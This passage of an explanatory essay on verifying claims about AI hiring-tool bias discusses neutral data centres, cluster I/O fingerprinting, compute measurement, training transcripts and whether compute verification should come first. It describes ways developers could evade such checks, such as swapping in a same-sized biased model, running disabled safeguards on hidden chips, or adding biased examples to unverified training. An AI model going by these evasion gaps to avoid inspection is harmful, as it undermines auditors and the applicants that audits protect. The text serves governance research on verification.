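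Harack and colleagues propose a more secure arrangement for rival countries, which would work as follows for a bias test:

1. The developer's data centre produces commitments to the model, the code and the data it uses.
2. The developer sends the real files, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and inspected.
3. The neutral data centre checks the files against the commitments.
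4. The auditor sends in its secret test cases, and only the result comes out.

A neutral data centre would be far too expensive to build for one CV screener. But if countries built one to check the largest models, they could add a bias test at little extra cost. Many hiring tools are built on those models, but the result would apply only to the underlying model, because each tool has its own prompts and thresholds.

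Commitments can also come from outside the AI chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic between a cluster and the outside world, at the point where the data centre connects to the internet, so that inspectors have raw evidence for later checks. For a chatbot, an auditor could use this record to pick past answers at random and ask the provider to reproduce them with the model that passed the bias test.

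Measuring the amount of computation can also expose some substitutions. Suppose a provider says it answers users with a model of 70 billion parameters but uses one with 9 billion. The smaller model needs about an eighth as many operations to produce the same amount of text, so inspectors who knew how much text the provider had produced could notice the shortfall. This measurement wouldn't reveal a switch to a more biased model of the same size.

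Training transcripts can support claims about how a system was designed. If a developer says that it reduced bias by reweighting its training data, the transcript should contain the reweighted data and the settings, and re-running part of the training would show whether the developer used them. Shavit's random inspection of chips also checks for missing transcripts, which could reveal that a developer trained another model that it left out of its search for less discriminatory alternatives.

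Shavit's method for checking training runs works only for large models. A developer can't easily hide months of training on thousands of registered chips, but the vendor of a CV screener could train a dozen alternative models in an afternoon. A training transcript also can't show whether a step taken to reduce bias narrowed the gap in outcomes between groups.

### Whether compute verification is the foundation

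Some researchers think that checks on compute have to come before most other checks on AI. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues this for proposals to slow the development of the most advanced AI. The argument is roughly:

1. A company that wants to break a rule can do so on chips that nobody monitors.
2. Verifying the rule therefore requires knowing about all the company's chips and what it uses them for.
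3. This is true even of rules about safeguards, because a company could switch the safeguards off on hidden chips.

Lifland reports medium confidence in the argument, and it is persuasive for rules that cover everything a company does. If a company promises not to train a dangerous model, it could still train one on half its chips even if the other half were perfectly inspected. But the second step of the argument doesn't follow for a claim about one product. If an auditor has recorded every decision a screener made, the vendor's hidden chips can't change the screener's pass rates. Lifland doesn't claim that they can, since the argument is about slowing AI development.

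Baker and colleagues argue more broadly that much of the work of verifying any rule is identifying which models, data and code a developer used, so that somebody can run the right tests on them. Bias auditors also need to know that they have the right model. But Baker and colleagues leave the quality of the tests out of their report and treat it as a separate unsolved problem. Proving which model is running doesn't show whether it passes men and women at similar rates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) likewise treats evaluating the most advanced models as a difficult problem in its own right.

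The report by Baker and colleagues also excludes small models and small-scale uses of large ones. They say their methods might verify a rule about 90% of a large model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a developer could break that rule with very little compute. A few thousand biased examples added at the end of training would easily fit in the remaining 10%.

Another reason not to make bias checks wait for compute verification is that some can already be done without counting chips. University researchers have measured disparities in millions of real hiring recommendations. Harack and colleagues favour compute because chips are physical and so easier to control than data or algorithms. But they conclude that rules about what data centres compute can't be verified today, and would become verifiable within about five years only with serious effort.

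Two other recent proposals suit claims about bias better than those that put compute first, because they let the claim determine which evidence to collect. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight, proof and infrastructure as three complementary approaches to verifying specific claims. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* emphasises repeatable tests by outsiders, records that reveal tampering, and cryptographic proofs.

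If a law banned untested hiring models altogether, a regulator would have to find the ones that employers hadn't declared. That would be the strongest case for starting with compute, but a hiring model can run on a single chip, and no satellite or power meter would pick that out. The regulator would do better to look at employers' purchasing records, job applicants' complaints and reports from recruiters who use the software.
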